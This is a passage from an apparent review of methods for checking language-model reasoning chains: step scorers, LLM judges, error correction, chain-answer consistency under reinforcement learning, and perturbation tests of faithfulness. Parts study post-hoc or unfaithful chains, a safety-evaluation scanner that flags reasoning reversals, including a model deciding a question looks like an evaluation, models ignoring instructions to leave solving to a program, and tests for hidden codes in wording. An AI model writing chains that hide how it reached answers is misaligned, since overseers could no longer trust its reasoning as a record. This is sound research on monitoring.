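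Algebra also allows exact checking. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, trained a small model to solve equations such as −4(2*x* + 13) + 10 = −122 by naming operations: subtract 10 from both sides, divide by −4, subtract 13, divide by 2, then answer 10. A program can carry out these operations. If the third were "subtract 12", the steps would end at *x* + 0.5 = 10.5, and an answer of 10 would be correct even though the steps didn't reach it.

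Nadgir and colleagues call the correctness of these steps *derivation accuracy*. Some versions of their model also wrote out the current equation after every operation, and those versions never reached a correct answer with wrong steps. In a version that never wrote the equation, 16.6% of correct answers came with wrong steps. That version got 58.7% of answers right, barely more than the 56.4% of a version trained to answer without steps, so its chains seem to have contributed little. The 16.6% figure is free of judge error, but it comes from one 1.5-billion-parameter model on one type of problem.

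For proofs, the exact checker is a proof assistant such as Lean, in which the writer spells out every inference. A small core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if all the inferences hold. The false positive rate among accepted proofs is therefore zero, as long as the formal statement means the same as the original problem.

Most chains are in ordinary language, though, and have to be translated first. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, turned to language-model judges partly because translation tools struggled with the breadth and ambiguity of proofs in ordinary language. If a translator fills a gap to get the proof accepted, it has verified its own argument instead of the model's. Better tools don't remove this problem, because a stronger translator can fill more gaps.

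### Trained step scorers

A trained step scorer, often called a process reward model, learns from labelled examples to give each step a score. ReasonEval, from Xia, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, is an early one built for evaluation. It estimates the probability that a step is correct and useful, correct but useless, or wrong. A step's validity score is the sum of the first two probabilities, and the chain's score is that of its worst step:

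$$S_{\text{chain}}=\min(S_1, S_2, \dots, S_N)$$

Taking the minimum means that good steps cannot compensate for a bad one, which fits the definition of a sound chain.

Xia and colleagues tested ReasonEval on 159 solutions with correct final answers, 83 of which contained a wrong step. The best version had an AUROC of 0.91, meaning that it ranked a random sound solution above a random flawed one 91% of the time. With the same base model, training on human labels for 75,000 solutions gave an AUROC of 0.85, while training on automatic labels for 440,000 solutions gave 0.77.

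Automatic labels usually come from running a model many times from a given step and counting how often it reaches the right answer. A strong model often repairs a bad step, so the bad step gets a good label. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, suspect that this teaches scorers to rely on the final answer. They damaged the reasoning in sound solutions but kept the correct answers. A 7-billion-parameter scorer, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, caught 93.8% of flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of the damaged ones. It also rejected about a fifth of the sound solutions.

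### Prompted judges and the Reasoning Jury

A prompted judge is a general language model instructed to look for mistakes. It has become the usual choice because it needs no special training and can grade any subject.

*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses several judges, called jurors. Each juror reads the problem, the numbered steps and the final solution, then lists defects with a severity from neutral to fatal. The jurors then argue about the lists until they agree or stop making progress. A moderator chooses who speaks, and sees the discussion but not the problem or the chain.

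A jury of four models graded chains that another model, nemotron-3-super, wrote for the 30 problems of AIME 2026. Nemotron-3-super attempted each problem 64 times, producing 1,920 chains, and 80% had the correct answer. The counts in the last row come from an experiment under the same settings, in which nemotron-3-super retried the chains that the jury had flagged.

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
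|---|---|---|
| Defects per chain | 0.99 | 4.86 |
| Fatal defects per chain | 0.17 | 2.31 |
| Chains with a defect above neutral | 505 of 1,536 (33%) | 372 of 384 (97%) |

The 0.17 is an average count, so at most 17% of the correct-answer chains had a fatal defect, and fewer if some chains had several. The jury's false positive rate for this model is 33% or at most 17%, depending on which severities count. Wang, Singh and colleagues did not validate the severity labels.

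The contrast between the columns is weaker evidence than it looks, because the jurors are strong models that can presumably solve many AIME problems themselves. If a juror recognizes that an answer is wrong, it can infer that the steps contain a mistake and keep looking until it finds one. It has less reason to look when it recognizes that the answer is right. This could account for some of the fourteenfold difference in fatal defects, even if the jurors checked the steps poorly.

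Human labels give a better test. In Hard2Verify, a set of 200 solutions to competition problems, people marked every step. A grader's score is the harmonic mean of the share of wrong steps it catches and the share of correct steps it passes. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 as a single judge. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 and caught only 62.5% of the wrong steps. Three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model that scored no more than about 69 alone, reached 82.3 after deliberating, at 16% of the cost of Claude Opus 4.6. The same three copies scored 61.5 on DeltaBench, which adds science and coding problems. Solutions in Hard2Verify average about nine steps, while the AIME chains averaged 154, so good scores on Hard2Verify may not carry over to the AIME chains.

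The rule for combining jurors' findings can also change the defect rate substantially, even when the same jurors read the same chains. When Wang, Singh and colleagues counted a step as wrong only if most jurors had flagged that exact step, the juries caught between 38% and 63% of the wrong steps. Pooling every juror's findings did about as well as deliberation.

### How a correct answer misleads a judge

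Sun and colleagues tested whether judges grade flawed reasoning more leniently when the answer is correct. Their 1,001 damaged solutions each had one of four flaws: a premise missing from the question, a missing essential step, shuffled steps, or a circular argument in place of the original. Nine reasoning models served as judges. They gave full marks to 90% to 97% of the undamaged solutions and marked down at least 97% of flawed solutions with wrong answers. But they rated many damaged solutions with right answers as flawless. The share ranged from 17% for Claude Fable 5 to 48% for GPT-5, and was 75% for the older o1.

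Some of this may be disagreement about the grading rules. A shuffled solution contains only correct steps, and a missing step is an omitted justification, which human graders also argue about. The 195 people who graded an easier subset did little better than chance on missing steps, although they judged 74.5% of the damaged solutions correctly overall. The judges caught most circular arguments, which are the clearest failures. But the judges also had instructions to mark down shuffled steps and invented premises, with worked examples of both.

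Sun and colleagues tested whether the correct answer was causing the leniency by intervening inside four open models. They took damaged solutions that a model had passed and, without changing the steps, replaced the model's internal activity at the answer with the activity that a wrong answer produces. Between 52% and 86% of the verdicts flipped, so the correct answer was a cause of the leniency, at least in those models.

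*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* found a similar effect in a published metric. CoT-Pass@k counts a question as solved if at least one of *k* attempts has the right answer and a chain that a judge approves. The paper took 720 solutions with correct answers from two small reasoning models, used a program to edit them, and recorded how often three judges approved each version. One of the three was R1-distill, the judge that the metric specifies.

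| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed mid-chain | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Same wrong answer written throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing a number in the middle made no measurable difference. Nobody checked whether later steps used that number, so a lenient reader might reasonably treat some of the edits as typos. That reasoning does not apply to the last row, where the edit does more damage than the one in the row above, but two of the judges approved more of the solutions.

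This makes the metric hard to interpret. The average gap between the plain measure (Pass@64) and the judged one (CoT-Pass@64) was 19.7 points for an older generation of models and 4.1 points for a newer one. The newer models may reason better, or their chains may contain less that these judges mark as wrong. The audit recommends that anyone proposing a judged metric first publish how the judge grades damaged chains with correct answers.

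Judges also vary when they grade their own flawed explanations. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models to write a correct answer with a deliberately flawed rationale, then asked each model to evaluate what it had written. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average was 0.58. GPT-4o scored 1.00, Gemini 3 Pro 0.90, Claude Opus 4.5 0.33 and GPT-5 −0.05. Standard errors for single models run up to about 0.2, and a low score can also mean that the model failed to write a flawed rationale. The scores still suggest that a newer model is not necessarily a better judge.

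### Judges on full proofs

Proofs often have no final answer that could bias the judge. Naik and colleagues had six models grade olympiad proofs that humans had also graded, and measured each model's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. It ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The prompt mattered more than the model. A prompt that demanded strict step-by-step checking cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%, because the model began rejecting correct proofs. A study that used this prompt would report far more flawed reasoning than one that used a looser prompt, even for the same reasoning. When judges accepted a flawed proof, they often repeated its bad inference as if it were valid or supplied the missing argument themselves.

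*RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes a judge doing the second of these when grading a student's geometry answer. The area was correct, but the student had not solved for the side lengths or explained why one of the conditions was invalid. The judge called the solution completely correct and credited the student with having solved the system "implicitly". *C2-Faith* (2026) examined o4-mini's explanations as a judge and found that it caught altered steps more often when they contained formulas it could check. It tended to accept altered steps that were phrased as routine moves, such as "let" or "substitute".

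Partial credit is harder to judge than pass or fail. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USAMO and had two experts grade the 48 solutions from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same grade to 58% of the solutions and grades within one point of each other to 85%. Their weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and penalises larger differences more, was 0.76, and none of the 20 models reached that level.

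Judges do better with a worked solution to compare against. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that, with a worked solution, cheap models matched frontier models at deciding whether a proof passed. A reference answer is much less useful because, as *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) points out, it does not help a judge find flaws in reasoning that reaches the correct answer.

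### The finding that 50–69% of correct answers have flawed reasoning

Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, reported one of the highest false positive rates for ordinary questions. Advani tested Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on school word problems (GSM8K), science questions (ARC) and questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA). The table gives the share of correct answers whose reasoning counted as flawed.

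| | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 44.3% | 59.2% | 62.7% |
| ARC | 45.8% | 47.0% | 61.4% |
| HotpotQA | 60.5% | 59.4% | 83.8% |
| Average | 50.2% | 55.2% | 69.3% |

Three language models scored every step 1 if it was correct, 0.5 if it was partly flawed and 0 if it was wrong. A chain's Reasoning Integrity Score is the average of its step scores, and a chain counts as flawed if that average is below 0.8.

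With averaging, the number of wrong steps a chain can contain and still pass depends on its length. One wrong step gives a four-step chain a score of 0.75, which fails, but gives a five-step chain exactly 0.8, which passes. A twenty-step chain can contain four wrong steps and still pass. ReasonEval's worst-step rule would fail all of these chains. The 0.8 rule therefore misses some unsound chains, and the true rate could in principle be higher than the reported one.

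Short chains are also sensitive to the exact cut-off. A three-step chain with one half-mark scores 0.83, which passes at 0.8 but would fail at 0.85, so raising the cut-off by 0.05 reclassifies every such chain. Advani tried cut-offs from 0.7 to 0.9 and chose 0.8 as the best balance between catching flawed chains and avoiding false alarms. Measuring that balance requires knowing which chains are flawed, and the paper describes no human labels for this.

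The validation it reports is a kappa of 0.657 on 500 steps, which measures how much the three judges agreed beyond chance. Judges that share a bias will agree even when they are wrong. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* makes this objection to the original validation of CoT-Pass@k, which also relied on agreement between judges.

The GSM8K row is the easiest to compare with other work. Its average is 55.4%, whereas human readers in *ProcessBench* found flawed steps behind only a few per cent of the correct GSM8K answers from 2024 models. These three models may be worse than the ones in *ProcessBench*, but the judges' false alarms could also explain much of the gap.

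### Correcting for the grader's errors

If 100 of 1,000 chains with correct answers are flawed, a judge that catches 90% of flawed chains flags 90 of them. If it also wrongly flags 15% of the 900 sound chains, that adds 135. The judge then reports that 22.5% of the chains are flawed, more than double the true rate of 10%. Most of the chains it flags, 135 of 225, are sound.

Let *f* be the true share of flawed chains, *c* the share of flawed chains the judge catches and *w* the share of sound chains it wrongly flags. The reported rate *r* is

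$$r = c f + w(1-f)$$

and solving for *f* gives

$$f=\frac{r-w}{c-w}=\frac{0.225-0.15}{0.90-0.15}=0.10$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model judges. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way and works out its sampling error.

If 5% of the GSM8K chains were flawed and the judges caught 90% of those, the first equation implies that the judges would have to flag about 54% of the sound chains to report 55.4%. Nobody has measured how often they flagged sound chains.

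The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of *c* and *w*, which come from a human-graded sample. Suppose that sample has 50 flawed and 50 sound chains, and the judge grades 1,000 others. The corrected 10% then has a margin of about 12 points either way, nearly all of it from the uncertainty in *w*. Grading 100 random chains by hand, without the judge, would give a margin of about 6 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when *c* and *w* are close together, because it then divides by a small number. The same paper considers an alternative, PPI++, which starts from the human-graded rate and adjusts it using the difference between the judge's rates on the human-graded sample and on the full set. If the judge is uninformative, the adjustment can shrink to zero, leaving the human-graded rate.

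A more serious problem arises when *c* and *w* come from other data. The formula still works if the share of flawed chains differs between the two sets, but not if the judge's error rates do. Those rates often differ, because they depend on the problems, the kinds of mistake and the model's writing style. In the table, a researcher applies *c* = 90% and *w* = 15% from an earlier study to four new sets of chains.

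| Actual *c* | Actual *w* | True rate | Judge reports | "Corrected" rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 15% | 10% | 22.5% | 10% |
| 90% | 20% | 10% | 27% | 16% |
| 90% | 5% | 10% | 13.5% | −2% |
| 60% | 5% | 30% | 21.5% | 8.7% |

A negative rate is at least obviously wrong. The last row is more dangerous because 8.7% looks plausible, even though the true rate is more than three times as high. This could easily happen if the earlier study used school problems and the new chains are about olympiad problems and contain subtler mistakes. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes the same point about content moderation, where error rates from a convenience sample give the wrong correction if the harder items also carry more weight in the final figure.

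For the false positive rate, the sample must consist of chains with correct answers. In tests by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5 caught at least 97% of flawed solutions with wrong answers, but only 52% of those with correct answers. Suppose 20% of correct answers have flawed chains, and the judge catches 52% of them and wrongly flags 5% of sound chains. It then flags 14.4% of all the chains. Correcting that figure with the 97% detection rate instead of the 52% gives about 10%, half the true rate.

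The error rates must also be measured on the same unit as the reported rate, so error rates for single steps cannot be used in a formula for whole chains. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studied judges of customer-transaction agents, acknowledges such a mismatch in its own estimates and treats them as rough. It also describes a judge that flagged nothing. If a judge misses most defects, a reported rate of zero is weak evidence about the true rate.

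### Chain length and self-correction

If each step has a 99% chance of being sound, independently of the others, then all the steps are sound in

$$0.99^{10}\approx 90\%\ \text{of ten-step chains}\qquad 0.99^{100}\approx 37\%\ \text{of hundred-step chains}$$

A model that writes ten times as many steps scores much worse under this rule, even though its steps are just as good. If each chain were graded by the average score of its steps, with a cut-off of 0.8, nearly all the hundred-step chains would pass. A comparison between a model that writes short chains and one that writes long chains can therefore depend more on the scoring rule than on the reasoning.

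Grader errors also compound with chain length. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of sound steps will flag 10% of perfect ten-step chains and 63% of perfect hundred-step chains.

But real mistakes are not independent. The Reasoning Jury flagged about 3% of the steps in the AIME 2026 chains. If those flags had fallen at random, only about 1% of chains with 154 steps would have had none. In fact, 54% of the chains had no defect above neutral. The flags were concentrated in a minority of chains, with about ten in each. Hard problems cause several mistakes at once, and one mistake leads to others. Nadgir and colleagues observed such "drift" in their algebra models, where an error in one equation carried over into later ones.

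Self-correction weakens the strict rule further, because the rule also fails chains whose mistakes the model has corrected. If the model corrects nine out of ten mistakes, the chance of an uncorrected mistake at each step falls from 1% to 0.1%. 90% of hundred-step chains then have no uncorrected mistakes, but the rule still passes only 37% of all hundred-step chains. It may even penalise a model for checking its work, since a bad idea that the model tries and then retracts still counts as a mistake.

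A grader who excuses corrected mistakes needs to check that the chain shows the correction. In the algebra study, models that rarely wrote out the equation often "recovered" from a wrong one, meaning that a later equation was correct even though it did not follow from the one before. Nadgir and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were no longer deriving each equation from the last. Such an unexplained return to the right value is closer to a miracle step than to an explicit correction like "wait, that should be 3", which is part of the argument.

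The number of false positives can depend heavily on the grading rule. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* examined 24 chains that had a correct answer and at least one reasoning error. In eight, the error was in an exploratory branch or the model repaired it before concluding. In seven, the error was in a side claim, and in another seven it was a numerical or algebraic slip that did not affect the conclusion. The argument for the answer failed in only two. A strict rule gives 24 false positives, a rule that allows exploratory and repaired errors gives 16, and a rule that counts only chains whose argument fails to support the answer gives two.

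## Checking that the answer is the one the chain reaches

To grade consistency, a judge only has to find the chain's conclusion and compare it with the answer. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, call the result the CoT and Answer Consistency Rate:

$$\text{consistency rate}=\frac{\text{responses whose answer the judge finds consistent with the chain}}{\text{all responses}}$$

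A wrong chain still counts as consistent if the answer matches it. *SAIL-RL* (Shu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) includes this rule in its judge's instructions, so a chain containing 1 + 1 = 3 passes if the answer is 3.

A judge who sees the answer may interpret a vague chain as supporting it. *Beg to Differ* (Ovalle, Ross and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by deleting the final answer and asking a second model which option the rest of the chain supported, with "inconclusive" as a choice. *TrAC* (2026) has the original model answer again from its finished chain. In the paper's example, the chain ends at *x* − 2 = 8 and the model answers 8, an intermediate value. The model answers 10 when prompted again after the same chain.

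Ovalle and colleagues graded about 65,000 responses to multiple-choice questions, mostly on history and politics, in six languages. Depending on the model, the chain failed to support the answer in 0.9% to 3.1% of English responses and 8.5% to 13.3% of Korean ones. Machine translation may account for part of that gap, since the researchers translated the Korean chains before grading them. The grader also matched the human choice in only 15 of 24 test cases.

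Mismatches were more common when the answer was wrong. Llama 4 Scout got 13% of the English questions wrong, and those responses accounted for more than half of its English mismatches.

### Training on answers alone

Several teams have found higher rates of mismatch between chain and answer in models that answer questions about images and video, especially after reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Huang and colleagues started with a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B already trained on worked chains. They trained it on 9,200 more questions, with rewards for correct answers, format and length. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the chains and answers were consistent. The last row of the table shows their own method, ACRE, which adds a reward for consistency.

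| | MathVista consistency | MathVista accuracy | MMVU consistency | MMVU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 85.2% | 68.0% | 82.3% | 61.3% |
| Answer-only reward | 81.3% | 70.4% | 79.7% | 60.8% |
| ACRE | 87.5% | 71.5% | 82.8% | 65.6% |

On MathVista, a set of mathematics questions with images, answer-only training raised accuracy and lowered consistency. On MMVU, a set of expert-level video questions, it lowered both. The drops in consistency were small, and human experts who read 50 responses per benchmark found differences of only two or three responses. Most of the mismatches existed before reinforcement learning began, when 15% to 18% of responses were inconsistent.

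In *CORA*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained four Qwen models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on spatial questions, mathematics and visual puzzles, and collected about 719,000 responses from early, middle and late in training. GPT-5 extracted each chain's conclusion and the final answer separately, then compared them. The researchers counted a response as inconsistent if the two differed or either was missing. Inconsistency persisted throughout training and often grew.

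After training, the inconsistency rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B ranged from 8% to 16% across five benchmarks. The smallest model, Qwen2-VL-2B, had a rate of 100% on PuzzleVQA, a set of visual pattern puzzles, but answered 51% of the questions correctly. A model's reasoning is very unlikely to contradict its answer every time, so most of these chains probably never reached a conclusion. Cao and colleagues suggest that small models may write incomplete or empty reasoning.

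### Which is right when they disagree

The results of the two studies are opposite. Huang and colleagues tested Video-R1-7B, another model trained by reinforcement learning, on MMVU. In 18.4% of responses the reasoning was correct but the answer was wrong, and in 2.5% the reverse was true. The model's accuracy was 62.9%, so it would have been about 79% if the model had always given the answer its chain supported.

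Cao and colleagues found that when the chain's conclusion and the answer differed, the answer was right more often. On PuzzleVQA, the chain's conclusion differed from a correct answer in 12.9% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's responses and from a wrong answer in 3.6%. The conclusion can have been right only in the second group, so the answer was right at least three times as often in these cases. In one of their examples from another benchmark, the model reasons that a trailer looks larger than a traffic cone, concludes "the trailer is closer to the camera", and then correctly answers "traffic cone".

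If the chain is usually right when it disagrees with the answer, this suggests that the model works out the correct answer but fails to give it at the last step. If the answer is usually right, this suggests that the model reaches it some other way, and that the chain is a poor guide to how.

Differences between the experiments may explain the conflict. Video-R1-7B answered multiple-choice questions, and Huang and colleagues argue that models trained this way learn habits about option letters, which could make a model pick the wrong letter after good reasoning. The PuzzleVQA test used the same kinds of puzzle as the training set, so the model could have learned to answer directly from the picture. Neither study tested these explanations against each other.

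### Why an answer-only reward permits the split

Both teams used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model makes several attempts at each question. Each attempt's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes everything in an attempt, including the chain, more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

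Suppose a model makes four attempts at the traffic cone question, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer. The last two columns show what happens if a matching chain earns another point.

| Chain concludes | Answer | Answer-only reward | Advantage | Reward with consistency point | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cone | Cone | 1 | +1 | 2 | +1.4 |
| Trailer | Cone | 1 | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cone | Trailer | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1.4 |
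| Trailer | Trailer | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Under the answer-only reward, training strengthens the bad chain in the second row and weakens the good one in the third. Across the four attempts, each conclusion is strengthened as much as it is weakened, so training doesn't push the model toward either one. The reward favours good chains only while the model's answers depend on its chains, because the first and last rows would then be more common than the middle two.

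The consistency point removes the gain for the mismatched correct answer, but it creates a new problem because a response that is wrong throughout now earns as much as a correct answer with a mismatched chain.

### What a consistency reward changes

To set a reward bonus, Huang and colleagues shuffled the answer options, kept the chain and asked the model to answer again. The bonus was 1 if both answers were the same and correct, 0.9 if they differed and one was correct, and 0.3 if they were the same and wrong. With the 0.9 bonus, the model is still rewarded for a good chain when its first answer is a slip. The method took 24% more computing time, and consistency rose above its level before reinforcement learning.

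The shuffle test doesn't quite measure whether the answer matches the chain. If a chain ends with "the answer is (C)" and shuffling moves that option to another letter, a model that follows the chain literally will still answer (C) and fail. Before reinforcement learning, the model chose the same option after shuffling on 31.4% of MMVU questions. Answer-only training raised this to 49.8%, even though the match between chain and answer got worse. ACRE raised it to 74.6%.

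Cao and colleagues trained a small classifier to score whether a reasoning chain supports its answer, and added the score to the reward when training Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The classifier matched GPT-5's labels 87% of the time, but only 81% on mathematics. To keep consistency from outweighing correctness, they calculated a separate advantage for each and gave consistency less weight.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, answer-only | Accuracy, with consistency | Inconsistency, answer-only | Inconsistency, with consistency |
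|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVBench | 77.8% | 78.2% | 8.1% | 7.4% |
| MathVision | 13.0% | 17.0% | 15.8% | 8.3% |
| MathVista | 67.9% | 69.3% | 9.9% | 6.5% |
| PuzzleVQA | 76.1% | 76.6% | 16.3% | 3.4% |
| AlgoPuzzleVQA | 31.3% | 31.8% | 12.5% | 2.5% |

Smaller models benefited less reliably. On MathVision, Qwen2-VL-2B became both less accurate and less consistent.

When Cao and colleagues added the two rewards, inconsistency on PuzzleVQA fell further, to 0.55%, but accuracy fell to 75.3%. Late in training, most attempts at a question are equally right or wrong, so differences in the combined score come mostly from consistency. Replacing the classifier with GPT-4o-mini caused a similar problem on CVBench. Inconsistency fell from 7.4% to about 6%, but the share of responses that were consistent but wrong rose from 19% to 22%.

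Shu and colleagues guard against this by multiplying three scores to get the reward: one for answer correctness, one for the chain (the average of checks on logic, facts and consistency), and one for correctly judging whether the question needed reasoning. A wrong answer therefore gets no reward beyond a small format bonus, however well it matches its chain. With this reward, the match between chain and answer stayed nearly perfect, while in a run that rewarded only the answer, it worsened late in training.

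Other teams report larger changes. In *GRPO-CARE* (2025), consistency on a video benchmark was 57.9% after training that rewarded only the answer, and adding a consistency bonus improved it by 24.5%. *Faithful GRPO* (2026) made consistency a constraint that training must satisfy, which cut inconsistency on seven spatial benchmarks from 26.1% to 1.7% and raised accuracy by 2%.

A model can become more consistent by taking its answer from the chain or by writing a chain that fits the answer it was going to give anyway, and both earn the same reward. On PuzzleVQA, CORA training raised the share of responses that were both correct and consistent by 11 points, but total accuracy rose by less than one point. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from chains matching correct answers more often. The consistency rate can't show whether the model learned to reason its way to those answers or only to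 justify them.

### Six kinds of mismatch

A single rate also doesn't show how the chain and the answer disagree. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (Santano, 2026) defines six categories for safety evaluations, where researchers often read the chain as evidence of how a model weighed a decision. Many questions in these evaluations have no correct answer, so the scanner, a prompted Claude Opus 4.6, checks only whether the answer follows from the reasoning.

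| Category | What the scanner looks for |
|---|---|
| Absent reasoning | The text doesn't engage with the question |
| Contradictory reasoning | The chain argues for incompatible conclusions |
| Apparent confusion | The chain is incoherent and builds towards nothing |
| Reasoning reversal | The chain concludes one thing and the answer commits to another |
| Reasoning abandonment | The chain raises specific points that the answer ignores |
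| Perfunctory reasoning | The chain is too thin to have produced so specific an answer |

In one case of *reversal*, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to guess which stage of its development some software build files would come from. Its reasoning first leaned towards pretraining, then concluded that the question looked like an evaluation, but it still answered "pretraining".

The example of *abandonment* is less clear. When gpt-oss-120b was asked whether to speed up drilling that might kill unknown organisms, it reasoned that it should not make a recommendation but could discuss the ethics and point to planetary protection guidelines. But it answered only "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The scanner flagged the missing discussion, but the chain had also ended by planning "a brief refusal".

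Santano constructed the example of *perfunctory* reasoning to test the scanner. The chain is one sentence, which restates that the model is an AI assistant organising a conference on sustainable agriculture. The answer is a detailed plan in eight parts.

Inconsistency rates ranged from 0% to 26%, though the 0% came from an evaluation with a single transcript. On open-ended moral questions, the rates were 0.9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.0% for gpt-oss-120b. On multiple-choice questions about stages of development, like the one with the build files, they were 15%, 26% and 7%, respectively.

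Most of the flagged cases had absent or perfunctory reasoning, which makes the high rates harder to interpret. Google provides only a summary of Gemini's chain, so a chain that looks thin may have been longer originally. One of the DeepSeek cases had no reasoning text. Outright reversals were much rarer. The scanner also caught only 71% of the inconsistencies in 60 labelled test transcripts, and none of the five with contradictory reasoning.

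### Letting a solver compute the answer

Another approach is to stop the model from writing the answer. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called *Faithful CoT*, in which a language model translates the question into a chain that mixes plain-language subquestions with code. A separate program, the solver, runs the code and returns the result as the answer. If a car park has 3 cars and 2 more arrive, the model writes code that stores 3 and 2 and adds them, and the solver outputs 5. The model cannot miscopy the answer, so the consistency rate is 100% by construction.

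With OpenAI's Codex as the translator, accuracy on GSM8K was 72.3%, up from 63.3% with an ordinary chain. When the model worked out the answer from the same kind of chain without the solver, accuracy fell by 50.8 points. The method did worse than an ordinary chain on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that depend more on knowledge, partly because the model often wrote invalid code.

The guarantee covers only the step from chain to answer. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the translation remains opaque, because nothing explains why the model turned the question into that particular chain. One of their StrategyQA examples asks whether Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success. The chain includes the false claim that Pakistan contains Afghanistan and India, but the solver still returns the correct answer, "True". The response is consistent even though its chain is unsound. If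 the model had settled on "True" before it wrote anything and then chosen subquestions that led there, the code, the answer and the consistency score would be the same, but the reasoning would be post-hoc.

This is a practical concern with reasoning models, because they write a long chain before they write the code. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) examined 2,000 responses from three such models to scheduling, logic and planning problems. The models had instructions to leave the solving to the program. In 85% of the responses, the model started working out the solution in its chain, and in 77% it reached a complete answer there.

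Most programs then solved the problem again independently, but 9% of those that ran took at least part of the answer from the earlier chain, and 47 only printed it. Among the printed answers that Amonkar and colleagues could check against the chain, all 26 that came from a correct chain answer passed, and all 19 that came from a wrong one failed. In these cases the solver adds no check, because the formal chain only repeats an answer the model already had.

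They largely prevented this by replacing the values in each problem with placeholders, which the program filled in only when it ran. The model could still write the program but no longer had the numbers it needed to solve the problem first. This removed 97% of the early solving without reducing accuracy.

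## Editing or removing the chain to see whether the answer changes

Researchers can't judge faithfulness from the text alone, so they test it by experiment. In a *perturbation test*, they edit, truncate or remove the chain and record whether the answer changes. If it does, the chain had some influence, although it may still leave out much of what the model did. If the answer stays the same, that doesn't necessarily mean the chain had no influence.

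### Four edits and what they rule out

Most of this work builds on *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), in which Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested an Anthropic model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 chains for each question, averaging about four sentences each.

Two of their edits test for post-hoc reasoning. In *early answering*, they cut the chain after a certain sentence and asked for the answer straight away. If the model gives the same answer from half a chain, the other half made no difference. In the second edit, another model rewrote one sentence so that it contained a mistake, and the original model continued the chain from there. In one question, 30% of a fictional people, the Huhulians, own a television and 24% of those own at least four, and the model has to find the share of all Huhulians who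 own at least four, which is 7.2%. When the edit changed 24% to 20%, the model worked out 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%, which shows that it was using the chain.

A chain might also improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to its content. Each extra token gives the model more computation, which it could use to solve the problem without relying on what the chain says. To test this, Lanham and colleagues replaced the chain with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest chain for that question. Accuracy did not rise on any task, which agrees with an earlier result from Wei and colleagues.

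The last test was for a hidden code, in which the choice of words carries information that a human reader would miss. Another model, which could not see the question, reworded only the beginning of the chain, because the last sentences usually state the answer. The original model then continued from there. Accuracy was almost the same, so the exact wording probably wasn't carrying the information.

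Each edit tests for one way a chain can be unfaithful, and there may be other ways that none of the edits test for. Lanham and colleagues had no independent record of how the model reached its answers, so they could not check whether the tests were accurate. They also point out that a post-hoc chain can be faithful, because a model could work out an answer internally and then write down the steps it used.

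### A truncation test worked by hand

Early answering gives one result for each point where the chain can end. The *area over the curve* (AOC) combines these results into one score. The chain for the Huhulian question has four sentences: 30% own a television; 24% of those own at least four; 24% of 30% is 7.2%; the answer is (D). The table shows how three hypothetical models might respond to this chain. Option (B), 24%, is a tempting wrong answer.

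| Sentences shown | Needs the calculation | Needs a start | Never needs the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B | B | D |
| 1 | B | D | D |
| 2 | B | D | D |
| 3 | D | D | D |
| 4 | D | D | D |
| **AOC** | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0 |

Let *c* be 1 where the answer matches the one from the full chain and 0 where it does not. Plotting *c* against the share of the chain shown, and joining the points with straight lines, gives the curve. For a chain of *n* sentences, the area above it is

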